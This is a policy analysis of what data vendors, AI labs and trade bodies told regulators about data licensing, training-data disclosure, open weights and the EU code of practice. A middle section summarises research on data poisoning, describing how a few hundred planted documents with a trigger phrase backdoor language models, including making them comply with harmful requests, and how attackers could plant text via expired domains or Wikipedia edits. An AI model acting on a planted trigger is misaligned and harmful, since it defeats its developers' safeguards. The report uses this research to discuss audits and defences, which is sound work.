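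## What did data vendors ask for?

Supplying AI developers is either a data vendor's whole business or the part it expects to grow, whereas the publishers who told the ICO they were licensing their archives earn most of their money in other ways. Data vendors' customers include the labs that new rules would bind, so a vendor that asks for strict rules may be asking a government to restrict its own customers.

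### Firms that sell licensed data

In June 2024, seven companies that license content for AI training formed the Dataset Providers Alliance. The founders, listed in NISO's *New Organization of Dataset Providers Formed* (2024), dealt in music, images, video, text and voice recordings. Two of them, Rightsify and GCX, are a parent company and its subsidiary, according to Cyprus Mail. Members agreed not to sell text gathered by web crawling, and not to sell voice recordings without the speakers' explicit consent. The ban on crawled text probably had little effect on founders that sold mainly music and images.

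In September 2024, the Dataset Providers Alliance published a position paper, rather than a consultation submission, that covered the questions governments were asking. According to BigDATAwire's *Dataset Providers Alliance Releases Extensive Position Paper on AI Data Licensing* (2024), the Alliance wanted an opt-in rule that would also let people choose which uses of their data to allow. It opposed government-mandated collective licensing, which it said could act as an "AI Tax" and stifle innovation. It wanted developers to negotiate directly with data owners in a free market instead.

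Supporting an opt-in rule and opposing a statutory licence both suit a seller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a music company pays composers £1 a track and sells the tracks to labs for £3. If labs may scrape recordings for free, many will not pay £3. An opt-in rule would end free copying. A statutory licence would too, but a public body would set the price. If it chose £1.50, a lab could train on any recording for half the company's price and would not need the company to find composers. The company could still sell cleaner files and better descriptions, but it would have to persuade labs that these were worth another £1.50.

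The "AI Tax" argument is weak because a private licence also costs the developer money, and in this example it costs more. A better argument is that a compulsory scheme might charge a lab for a whole catalogue when it wanted only a small part. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* finds significant structural limitations in every collective model it examines, so the Alliance may be right to doubt them. But direct negotiation doesn't help an illustrator whom no lab will contact.

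The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) sells collective licences on behalf of publishers and other owners, so it may have had more reason than the Alliance to favour collective schemes. It stressed to the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its own were "fully voluntary". *The United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry on AI* (Kaufman, 2023) reprints much of the submission. Kaufman runs both business development and government relations at CCC, so he is responsible for selling its licences and for telling officials why developers need them.

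CCC wanted copyright to remain opt-in and said getting owners' consent in advance was feasible. It claimed enough licensed material existed to build "reliable, workable, and trustworthy AI". Its AI licences at the time were mostly for companies, researchers, universities and schools, so its experience was better evidence about specialist tools than about general chatbots. One reader wrote that the submission "hardly passes the laugh test". Another asked what a licence to train on a journal article would cost. Kaufman replied that prices depended on the use and both parties' business models, and gave no figure.

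CCC made a better argument against opt-outs. Like other copyright owners, it pointed out that owners cannot mark copies of their work on other people's websites as opted out. It also gave an example in which owners could not have the copies removed. A group had posted technical standards online over their owners' objections, and a court had held that the posting was fair use.

The Digital Media Licensing Association, or DMLA (2023), represents companies that license photographs and video. It told the Copyright Office that an AI licensing market already existed and named some of the buyers. It said Shutterstock had licensed images, videos, music and metadata to OpenAI for its image generator, and the developer BRIA AI had trained on licensed content from Getty and others. OpenAI could have contradicted this account if it was wrong. DMLA also said its members' pictures came with captions, dates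 and signed releases from the people in them, and that models trained on them "may have less bias and errors", but it offered no test results to support this.

DMLA was much less keen on consent when its own members would have to ask for it. It thought a federal law giving people control over the commercial use of their likeness might be an improvement, provided that its members could license pictures without this counting as a commercial use requiring permission. Part of this exemption is reasonable, since a news agency could hardly ask a politician's permission to sell an unflattering photograph, but the exemption DMLA described was broader than news. The Dataset Providers Alliance agreed with DMLA about copyright owners but differed about the people in recordings and pictures, and supported a federal bill to penalise unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses.

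### Getty and Shutterstock

Getty Images is a much larger company than any of the Alliance's founders, with nearly 600 million pictures and videos and about 800,000 business customers. Its *Comments in Response to the Request for Information* (2025), submitted to the White House, asked the government to require full transparency about training data, reject blanket indemnity for AI providers, and reject any system that made copyright owners opt out. It also asked the government to affirm that training is not fair use when a commercial model's output competes in the same market as the owners of the training data.

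Getty had trained its image generator only on its own library, so it could have met a transparency rule with one sentence, which a lab that had scraped billions of pages could not have done. Getty also said its models could not produce images that violated anyone else's rights. If so, it had little use for an indemnity. Each of the four rules would have burdened its competitors more than it burdened Getty.

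Getty said it was not asking for protection from competition, but its proposed test for fair use depended on competition. Under this test, a lab that trained a medical system on Getty's photographs might still have claimed fair use, but a lab that used them to build an image generator could not have. The Copyright Office came to a similar view two months later, so the request had some legal basis as well as serving Getty's financial interests.

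Getty has since shown how it would use the right to refuse. In June 2026 it agreed to let ChatGPT display its pictures in search results. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) explains that the agreement does not allow OpenAI to train on the pictures, which keeps Getty's library from improving a potential competitor. Shutterstock has sought deals much more actively than Getty, and has made them with OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. The two companies sell similar pictures to similar customers, and planned to merge until they abandoned the idea in July 2026. A duty to license would bring Shutterstock more buyers. It would also give Getty a veto, which a statutory licence would take away.

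Photographers do not necessarily earn money from these deals. Getty says it pays creators a continuing royalty when its own models use their work. But Reema Selhi of DACS, a collecting society for artists, told a UK Parliament committee that Getty's agreement with the AI search company Perplexity was a deal for access to content, not a copyright licence that benefits rights holders. DACS would like to sell such licences itself, so it also had an interest in the distinction.

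Getty argued its case publicly in Britain. In early 2024 its chief executive, Craig Peters, said the prime minister had to choose between backing the creative industries and gambling on an AI boom, according to IBTimes UK's *Getty Images CEO Calls for Supporting Creative Industries*. News Media Coalition's *Getty Images Co-Founder Calls Out AI’s Copyright ‘Giveaway’* quotes a letter to *The Times* in which Mark Getty called unpaid commercial use of others' work "exploitation". Neither man distinguished between being paid for pictures and being free to refuse a buyer, although Getty's own deals depend on that distinction.

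James Smith, chief executive of Human Native AI, a smaller British vendor, told a UK Parliament committee that his start-up wanted to enable more licensing by AI companies and that the Startup Coalition represented it. But the Coalition had asked the government for a broad copyright exception with no opt-out, under which labs would have needed far fewer of the licences Human Native was set up to arrange. A trade body usually follows the majority of its members, so an official who read only the Coalition's submission would not have known that some start-ups stood to lose from the exception.

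### Scale AI and the market for labelled data

In 2021, US financial regulators asked how banks were using AI and managing its risks. Scale AI, a well-known data-labelling firm, replied in *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* that raw data is "useless for training AI models" without clean, high-quality annotations. A few lines later, it offered to supply annotations at low cost with guaranteed quality.

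"Useless" was too strong even then. The year before, OpenAI, which Scale listed as a customer, had trained GPT-3 on raw web text, which needs no labels because the model learns by predicting the text itself. Scale's claim was more accurate for the documents banks handle. A program that reads pay slips has to learn which number is the salary, and usually a person has to mark the salary on example pay slips first.

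Much of the submission reads like a bid for work. When the regulators asked about the difficulties small banks face, Scale suggested hiring "third-party machine learning companies, like Scale". When they asked how banks should manage the risks of outside suppliers, Scale recommended suppliers with a strong reputation, security audits and government experience, and gave itself as an example. The submission ended with a list of Scale's contracts, including five government contracts worth about $97 million in total. Of that, $90.1 million was for research on annotated datasets for the US Army.

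By 2023, Scale had also started to ask for testing. Its white paper, Scale AI (2023), recommended that every federal agency plan for "AI-ready" data, meaning data labelled and organised for use in AI. It also recommended that the government mandate tests for any large language model on a government network, with stricter tests for riskier uses. Scale sells a testing service that it says both OpenAI and the Pentagon's AI office use.

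Scale AI's summary of its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentions neither request. The company said it had asked for a review of existing export controls before any new ones, more government use of AI, and support for a workforce that can train and evaluate models. The request about data returned the next month in *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025), the testimony of Scale's chief executive to a House committee. Wang said that China led on data, the US led on compute and the two were level on algorithms. He asked Congress to make all government data AI-ready and put it in a National AI Data Reserve, and to consider tax credits for private investment in data.

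Wang's evidence that China was ahead included seven data-labelling bases that China had announced and Scale's own estimate that Chinese spending on AI-ready data was billions of dollars a year. That estimate may be correct, but American labs were spending heavily too. According to Scale's white paper, leading companies spent billions a year on their data. Wang gave no American total to compare with the Chinese estimate.

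In late 2025, Scale AI responded to a White House request for views on speeding up scientific research. It asked for dedicated funding for AI-ready datasets and for shared tests of scientific AI tools. The company said it had focused on "the elements most relevant to our business model", which is more candid than most firms are.

| Date and audience | What Scale asked for | What Scale was selling |
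|---|---|---|
| 2021, financial regulators | Investment by banks in labelled data and monitoring tools | Labelling, document processing and software for finding a model's errors |
| 2023, federal agencies | AI-ready data plans; compulsory tests of language models on government networks | Labelled data for government and labs; a platform for testing models |
| April 2025, Congress | A National AI Data Reserve; an AI agent programme in every agency within a year | Training data for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI; AI agents for military planning |
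| Late 2025, White House science office | Funding for AI-ready datasets and shared tests | Data preparation and model testing for the Pentagon |

The Pentagon contract in the last row dates from September 2025 and allows up to $100 million of spending over five years (Çelebi, 2025, *Scale AI secures $100 million Pentagon contract for AI platform deployment*). Scale's requests closely match its products in every row, but this doesn't show that Scale invented the need, since it may have built the products because it saw the need first.

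Scale's links with officials went beyond its submissions. In 2023 Michael Kratsios, then a managing director at the company, recommended test and evaluation to Congress and cited an event where more than 2,000 people had probed eight language models on a platform that Scale built. By July 2025 he was director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Zhang, 2025), and his office had sought the views that went into the Action Plan. Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed the finished plan and said many of its pillars closely reflected the company's recommendations. Many other firms had also asked for more exports and faster adoption, and officials did not have to name the plan's sources, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from Scale.

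Two months after Wang's testimony, Meta invested $14 billion in Scale, and Wang left to lead AI work at Meta. The press soon reported that Google and OpenAI were cutting back their business with Scale, presumably to keep a competitor's partner from seeing what they were training on. If the reports were right, government contracts became more important to Scale just as it was asking for more government spending on data. In its late-2025 submission, Scale described itself as a supplier to "leading technology companies" without mentioning Meta's stake. An official comparing the views of labs and vendors could easily have counted Scale as independent of the labs.

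### Selling access and selling locks

Some firms make money by scraping websites and others by blocking crawlers. The scraping companies that wrote to the ICO argued for access, as expected.

Barriers to crawling can benefit a scraping company, however, because a lab could write its own crawler if every page were open. A firm such as Bright Data can charge more when websites are hard to copy, as long as the law does not forbid getting round the obstacles. In January 2024 Bright Data defeated Meta's claim over scraping public pages without logging in.

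Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites from attacks, also sells tools that block AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking them by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. Cloudflare would gain little from a law that ended unwanted scraping, because nobody would then need to block it. It would probably do best under an opt-out or a patchily enforced opt-in rule, since website owners would want technical help to keep out crawlers they had refused. In January 2026 it bought Human Native, so it now has an interest in licensing too.

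Reddit charges for access to its forums and has sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping them without paying. It belongs to the camp that favors restrictions on access, but stronger copyright would help it less than Getty because Reddit's users own what they write. An opt-in copyright rule might therefore give the right to refuse to millions of users rather than to Reddit. The company would benefit more from a rule that made its terms of service binding on crawlers. Common Crawl gives its archive away and belongs to neither camp, although it accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023.

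The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, took evidence on AI and copyright on 9 December 2025. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) lists three witnesses on the first panel: a professor of computer vision, an engineering executive from Cloudflare and a co-founder of ProRata.ai, which sells technology for crediting and paying the sources of AI answers. Both companies earn more if AI developers have to pay for web content.

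### What vendors know, and what they left out

Vendors' evidence deserves attention even though they are selling something. They know what it takes to clear the rights in a million photographs, how often labellers disagree and why datasets go wrong, and very few others do apart from the labs that buy from them. In 2023, DMLA could describe deals to license pictures for training, while labs were telling the same agency that licensing at the necessary scale was impossible.

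But vendors mostly left out prices and performance figures. CCC and DMLA gave no prices. Scale's 2021 list gave the value of each government contract but marked all three commercial ones "Unable to disclose". Scale also claimed that its tailored systems significantly outperformed those of other suppliers, again without a figure. Contracts often forbid disclosure, and the White House had asked respondents to leave out confidential information. Regulators therefore received much first-hand testimony that licensing and labelling were possible, but little information about their cost.

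Some of the requests would serve the public as well as the vendors. The Alliance, DMLA and Getty all wanted labs to disclose their training data. This would help them sell documented datasets, but it would also help a novelist find out whether a lab had copied her book. In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which has no commercial stake, supported the same rule. According to Mondaq, it called for mandatory transparency and a licensing-first approach, and rejected a data mining exception for commercial use. The committee (2026) also wanted developers to obtain permission, pay fairly and open their training data to scrutiny. Its support is some evidence that disclosure serves the public, but the evidence is weaker because the committee heard from companies that sell licensing and blocking tools.

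Scale's proposal to test language models before the government relies on them would likewise benefit both taxpayers and Scale. Taxpayers gain if an agency learns, before buying a model, that it invents facts. Scale's white paper left the standards to each agency, which limits the risk that a vendor sets a test only its own product can run. Barring firms from testing models for which they supplied training data would be a further safeguard, because they would otherwise be evaluating their own work. That rule would cost Scale some business, because some of its data customers also buy testing.

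Public funding for scientific datasets could also be worthwhile, because one carefully documented collection can serve thousands of researchers. Its value depends largely on who holds the rights to the data. Scale wanted private firms to keep the right to commercialise what they developed, and the government to keep enough rights for auditing and public benefit. Universities could reuse the data freely if the government's rights were broad enough. Otherwise, the public might pay to have its own data labelled and then pay again to use the result.

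## What did firms tell NTIA and the European Commission about disclosing and checking training data?

Training data determine much of what a model can do, including things its developer would rather it could not do. A government that cares about safety therefore has reason to ask what went into a model, regardless of who owns the data or should be paid for it. NTIA raised the subject in its consultations on AI accountability in 2023 and on open-weight models in 2024, and the European Commission raised it when it consulted on its code of practice.

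### How training data affect safety

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without this step solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement. The drop may have been small because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at.

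Specialised facts seem easier to leave out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on "dual-use" biology, meaning research that could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine. They dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list of technical terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In a more precise version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. That step used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

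The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but matched unfiltered models on the other tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Retraining is the main worry with open weights because anyone who downloads them can do it and the developer cannot recall them.

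Filtering alone does not make a model safe. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and an attack that combined retraining with such information defeated every defence the researchers tried. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters and were far less capable than the ones labs sell.

Training data can also introduce unintended problems. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of them, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger phrase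 and to write normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests while including examples that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

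Neither kind of finding is easy to check from outside a lab. Anyone can test the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only Moonshot has the version trained on the full data and knows exactly what it took out. Someone who doesn't know the trigger phrase is very unlikely to discover a planted backdoor by testing the finished model. An auditor with a record of the lab's sources could check whether it had used a website later found to carry planted pages, and one with access to the data could search for the pages themselves.

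Some of the researchers work for organisations with a stake in the debate. EleutherAI, which worked on the filtering study with the UK AI Security Institute, releases open models, while Anthropic, which worked on the poisoning study with the same institute and others, sells closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, so others can repeat the experiment. Firms that answered the consultations rarely provided comparable material.

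### What NTIA heard about audits

The labs' answers to NTIA's 2023 consultation were mostly about testing finished models. Anthropic asked the government to fund better tests, require companies to disclose their testing methods and results, and let qualified outsiders examine the most capable models. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models and described how it brought in outside experts to look for faults. Google wanted existing regulators to supervise AI in their own sectors and did not want a new AI agency.

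A regulator could learn from tests like these what a model does, which is probably the most urgent thing to know. Copyright owners would learn very little about where the lab got its data, so a lab could support demanding tests without making it easier for anyone to sue. Firms that sell evaluations had their own reasons to support them.

In its March 2024 report, NTIA gave disclosure of training data details "to appropriate parties" as an example of a useful policy. It called disclosure an "accountability input", because disclosure protects people only if a regulator, court or customer can act on it. A hospital that learns a diagnostic model's training data included few children can refuse to use the model on children, but only if it reads the documentation and has another option. NTIA also said that researchers and evaluators needed adequate access to the parts of an AI system. It recommended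 better standard disclosures, such as datasheets that describe a dataset, and independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems.

More than 90% of the organisations that commented mentioned data protection and privacy. NTIA treated this partly as a warning about audits, which can expose personal information if auditors collect or publish too much.

NTIA also received many comments about copyright, but it left the subject to the Copyright Office and the patent office. This sensibly avoided duplicate work, but it meant that one agency considered which works a lab had copied while another considered whether the lab's system was trustworthy. Neither had to design a single record covering both questions, although a lab would compile most of that record from the same files.

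### What firms told NTIA about open weights

Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models and earned nearly all its money from advertising, made the broadest case for open weights in the 2024 consultation. Meta (2024) argued that outsiders find and fix faults faster when they can examine a model. It said closed models create "an illusion of security" because their weights can leak, and then only the developer knows enough to limit the harm.

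Meta did not extend this argument to training data. It told NTIA that developers should share datasets "less routinely" than weights, and that forcing them to give third parties access "would exponentially increase risk". It cited privacy, because scraped data include personal details. When it trained Llama 2, it excluded some websites that commonly carry such details, including LinkedIn, but filtering cannot remove them all.

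The privacy risk is real, though Meta did not quantify it. The risk is much greater if a lab publishes a dataset than if a few auditors search it under supervision, and Meta's wording covered both. Anyone can already download Common Crawl, one of the training datasets Meta mentioned. If outside scrutiny makes weights safer, it should make data safer too, at least where privacy allows. Book authors were suing Meta at the time, so it also had a legal reason to keep outsiders away from the data.

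Meta weakened its case by conceding that faults in open models can be harder to fix, because the developer cannot send out a patch. It also conceded that releasing a model might not make business sense when training the next generation could cost more than $1 billion. Meta had already withheld the weights of a model that imitates voices.

OpenAI (2024) sold access to its models through an API and ChatGPT, and it supported both API and open-weight releases. Its best evidence for the API was that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and cut them off, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. OpenAI also said, more plainly than most firms in these consultations described their commercial motives, that it had chosen an API for GPT-3 partly because the revenue would pay for its research.

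OpenAI wanted developers to assess the risk of catastrophe only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This would cover OpenAI and exempt most of its smaller competitors. OpenAI reasoned that expensive models would be the most capable, and that assessments would take up too much of a small developer's budget. A model's cost is a reasonable guide to its general ability but not to what is in its training data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models that cost a tiny fraction of OpenAI's threshold, and a cheap model trained mainly on hazardous biology might be more capable in that field than an expensive one trained on filtered data. OpenAI's comment does not mention documenting training data, but it recommends checking what a model can do after a malicious user has fine-tuned it.

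Google released small open models called Gemma and sold access to its larger Gemini models. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) said the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks, but that some future models, such as those able to speed up the development of hacking tools, might need "a presumption against the open release of their weights". Before releasing weights, developers might have to offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period without a major safety incident. Google already sold its best models this way, so the rule would have affected it little, while a developer whose business depended on open releases would have had to wait. The advice still looks sound, because Moonshot later planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within 12 days of launching its API, and the model solved most of the hacking tasks in the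 lab's test even after filtering.

Anthropic, which sold only closed models, published the essay *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* as the consultation was closing. It argued that the most capable models should pass outside tests whether or not their developers release the weights. The requirement would apply to open and closed models alike, but it would be harder for an open model to pass because users can remove its safeguards.

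IBM sells software and consulting to businesses, and it releases open models that help sell both. In its response to the White House's request about the AI Action Plan, IBM (2025) claimed there was "a lack of evidence around risk of open access to model weights" and that the benefits were "overwhelmingly evident". It cited NTIA's final report for the finding that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, but left out the finding that there was also not enough to rule them out.

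Most other companies also wanted open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises twelve company comments, but the Initiative campaigns for openness and chose comments it liked. a16z, which had invested in the open-weight lab Mistral, told NTIA to be wary of claims about danger made by AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". Databricks wanted to allow open weights "even at the frontier level", and released an open-weight model on the day the consultation closed. It also wanted the legal duties to fall on whoever deployed a model, usually one of its customers.

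Of the twelve summaries, only Uber's mentions open data. Uber argued that accountability required weights, code and data to be widely available. It mostly uses AI that other firms develop, so it would gain from openness and had few training secrets to protect. Among the nonprofits, EleutherAI wanted outsiders to be able to examine training data for signs that a model was unsafe for a particular use. MLCommons, which develops standard AI tests, said open data help people understand what a safety test is measuring.

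Trade bodies avoided the subject when their members disagreed about it. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) was submitted on behalf of roughly 375 companies, including both providers and users of digital content. It recommended an approach based on risk and the degree of openness, which would not commit a publisher or a software company to much.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended no immediate limits on open weights, but said the government should collect evidence, work out which signs of danger would justify action, and keep the power to restrict future models. It also recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits, disclosures and transparency, including for closed models. The report distinguished between sharing training data and describing it. A developer can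 publish a datasheet on how it collected and labelled its data without releasing the data, so Meta's objection to compulsory access did not apply to compulsory documentation.

NTIA judged open models by their "marginal" risk, the risk they add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Meta had recommended this test, citing researchers at Stanford and Princeton who also recommended it to NTIA directly. The test is reasonable, since it would be odd to ban a model for providing information that is in any library. But it requires evidence of what a model adds, which comes mostly from people who can study the model and its data. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

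Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, so nobody had a duty to act on it. NTIA itself had no power to require the audits.

### How the European code changed

European labs and rights holders had more to gain or lose from the wording of the code of practice. The code would set out how providers could meet the AI Act's duties to document their training data for regulators and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. It would also cover the Act's safety duties for the most capable models, which the Act assumes are those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

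The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July. Over that time they weakened and then dropped a commitment on datasets that labs get from others. In the first draft, signatories would check a dataset's copyright position before signing a contract for it. In the third, they would make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. The final code has no such commitment. This was a substantial concession, because labs get much of their data from others. It also removed a check that might have helped safety, since a lab that has to ask how a supplier collected its data is more likely to notice that the supplier doesn't know.

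Other commitments remained in a narrower form. Signatories must not crawl websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. They must obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable opt-outs, and accept complaints from copyright owners. The copyright chapter does not require labs to tell an owner whether they copied a particular work.

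AI labs and rights holders both objected to the drafts. In February 2025 Google's Kent Walker criticised the draft commitments on copyright and outside testing as a step in the wrong direction, and Meta's Joel Kaplan called the requirements unworkable. A coalition of European rights holders said it would prefer no code at all to the third draft. Complaints from both sides do not show that the experts found the right balance, because the small number of labs that sent written objections could refuse to sign, while the code did not need the rights holders' signatures.

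The transparency chapter of the final code contains a form on which a developer records where its data came from, how it selected the data, roughly how much there was, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the form and must keep it confidential. The safety and security chapter lists filtering the training data as a way to reduce risk. It also requires independent outside tests of the most capable models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the lab cannot find a qualified tester.

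| Company | Position on open weights in the US | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | For open weights, against compulsory access to training data | Refused to sign |
| OpenAI | For both open weights and APIs, with risk assessments only for the costliest models | Signed all three chapters |
| Google | For many open models, with a possible presumption against the most dangerous | Signed all three chapters, with published reservations |
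| Anthropic | The same outside tests for open and closed models | Signed all three chapters |
| IBM | For open weights, citing a lack of evidence of risk | Signed all three chapters |

Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part an overreach. It therefore committed to assess dangerous capabilities but did not sign the two chapters that deal most directly with the sources of training data, though it still has to comply with the Act on those subjects.

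Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had told NTIA the year before that it wanted common standards for assessing risk, so it was not opposed to standards in general. Its refusal to sign fits its earlier objection to outsiders seeing its data, but it also fits its general opposition to European regulation. Signing required little of some firms, such as Bria, which trains its image generators on licensed pictures and so had no pirated or opted-out material to worry about.

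### A summary for copyright owners

The Act required the AI Office to provide a template for the public summary, so the summary has a separate document. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template should help providers meet their legal duty and support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law.

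In the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the kinds of training data and their overall size. For text, the size can be as vague as "between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens". The provider also names the largest public datasets, says whether it has bought licences from rights holders, and describes any use of customers' data or synthetic data. For scraped material, it lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content it took. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

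This is a compromise between what labs and rights holders had demanded elsewhere. A newspaper group would probably find its domain on the list and could use it to start negotiations or a lawsuit, as OpenAI had warned the UK government, but a novelist whose book was on a pirate site would probably learn nothing. The template does not require a list of works, so labs were spared a task that Anthropic had called difficult if not impossible.

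Open Future, a European think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a fuller summary of training data in 2024, partly because people other than copyright owners also have a legitimate interest in that data. A safety auditor, for example, needs different information than a publisher does. Suppose a lab scrapes a scientific publisher's website with 50,000 papers, of which 40 describe how to make a virus spread more easily. If the summary lists the site's domain name, the publisher can learn that the lab copied the site, but the auditor still can't tell whether the 40 papers stayed in the training set.

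In the template, labs describe how they removed illegal content, such as images of child abuse. But a published virology paper is legal, so a lab could complete the summary accurately without mentioning whether it had filtered out any biology data.

| Question | Public summary | Form for the AI Office | Supervised access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lab scrape a large publisher's website? | Usually | Not necessarily | Yes |
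| Did it train on a particular novel? | No | No | Yes, if the text is searchable |
| Did it filter out hazardous but legal material? | Only if it volunteers this | In general terms | Yes, and the auditor can check how well |
| Did it include a page known to carry planted text? | No | No | Yes |

Searching the data also has limits, because an auditor looking for 250 planted documents among hundreds of millions would need to know roughly what they looked like. Access is most useful for checking specific claims and for investigating after something has gone wrong. For example, an auditor could count the hazardous documents in a random sample of those a lab's filter had approved, and check a sample of those it had removed to see whether it was discarding a lot of harmless science.

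The code and the template both rely on developers to describe their own work accurately. Labs with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries for them, so it will take time to see whether the descriptions are useful.

### Do trade secrets and security justify secrecy?

When Google signed the code, it warned that rules exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. This is a fair objection to some kinds of disclosure. A lab may spend a lot working out what mixture of data to use, how to filter it, and which questions to pay experts to answer, and a competitor that could read all this could skip that work. A list of large websites reveals much less, because every lab already knows about sites like Wikipedia and Reddit, and companies often announce their own licensing deals.

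IBM has published lists of the datasets behind some of its Granite models. Its customers are businesses that worry about legal claims, so documentation helps it sell, and a lab that competes mainly on performance might lose more by disclosing its data. Still, IBM's example shows that a commercial developer can name its sources and stay in business. The trade-secret objection is much weaker against confidential disclosure to a regulator. Drug companies give regulators detailed manufacturing information that they would never publish. A regulator could leak the data, but that is a reason to limit how many officials see it and where.

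Firms also made security arguments. Meta had told the Copyright Office that disclosure would help foreign rivals, and Google had told the UK government that attackers could use it to target a model. Research on data poisoning partly supports Google. An attacker who knows which small websites a lab relies on could buy one whose registration has expired and plant text on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that this was possible for well-known image datasets, and that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before someone copied it for a training set. So a lab should not publish the dates of its next crawl.

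But keeping training sources secret is a poor defence when an attacker needs only a few hundred documents. Anyone can guess that labs scrape popular sites that accept public contributions, and can plant text there without seeing a list of sources. Secrecy also stops outsiders who might notice the planted pages from checking the sources. If firms named their sources after training but kept crawl schedules and filters confidential, the disclosure would help attackers little.

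The strongest security argument against disclosure concerns the material a lab removes. A public list of every document that a filter had judged useful for making biological weapons would show anyone who wanted to make one what to read. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using the standard set of hazardous biology papers, which its makers release only to researchers who register. Similar controlled access would suit audits and would answer much of Meta's privacy objection. It would not answer the objection that outsiders might find evidence for a lawsuit, which firms seldom raise with safety agencies.

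Lawsuits have probably done more than trade secrecy to discourage firms from documenting their training data. In February 2023 Meta published the mixture of data behind its first Llama model, including the Books3 collection. Writers who sued Meta in July 2023 used that disclosure in their complaint. Meta described the data for Llama 2, released the same month, only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The writers had a legitimate complaint and could hardly have made it without the disclosure. But other labs could see that disclosing its data had made Meta easier to sue, and safety researchers lost the information too.

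### How consent rules can shut out researchers

Labs have cited safety and research to argue for free access to data. This argument serves their interests, but it is partly true. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained on a dataset drawn from Common Crawl. If most websites had blocked Common Crawl, the researchers would have had to buy data or ask a lab for it, and the lab could have refused or asked to approve the results.

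Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that robots.txt files fully restricted crawling of more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a widely used public dataset based on Common Crawl. They warned that this would affect academic and noncommercial work as well as commercial AI. A large lab can respond by signing a licence or using data from its own platform, but a university group usually can't do either.

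The EU's exception for scientific research protects some of these researchers by letting universities and other non-profit research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, even if the owner has opted out. The exception does not clearly cover a commercial evaluation firm, even one doing the independent tests that the code requires. It also gives researchers no right to see a lab's own data.

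In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which machine-readable opt-outs the code's signatories should recognise besides robots.txt. Robots.txt identifies a crawler by name, not by how the copies will be used. A newspaper that blocks Common Crawl to keep its articles from labs therefore also keeps them from academics who use the archive to study how the labs' models fail. A standard that let owners refuse commercial training but allow safety research would help both owners and researchers, though owners would need some way to find out whether a lab was using the research copies.

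## How well does a firm's business model predict its position?

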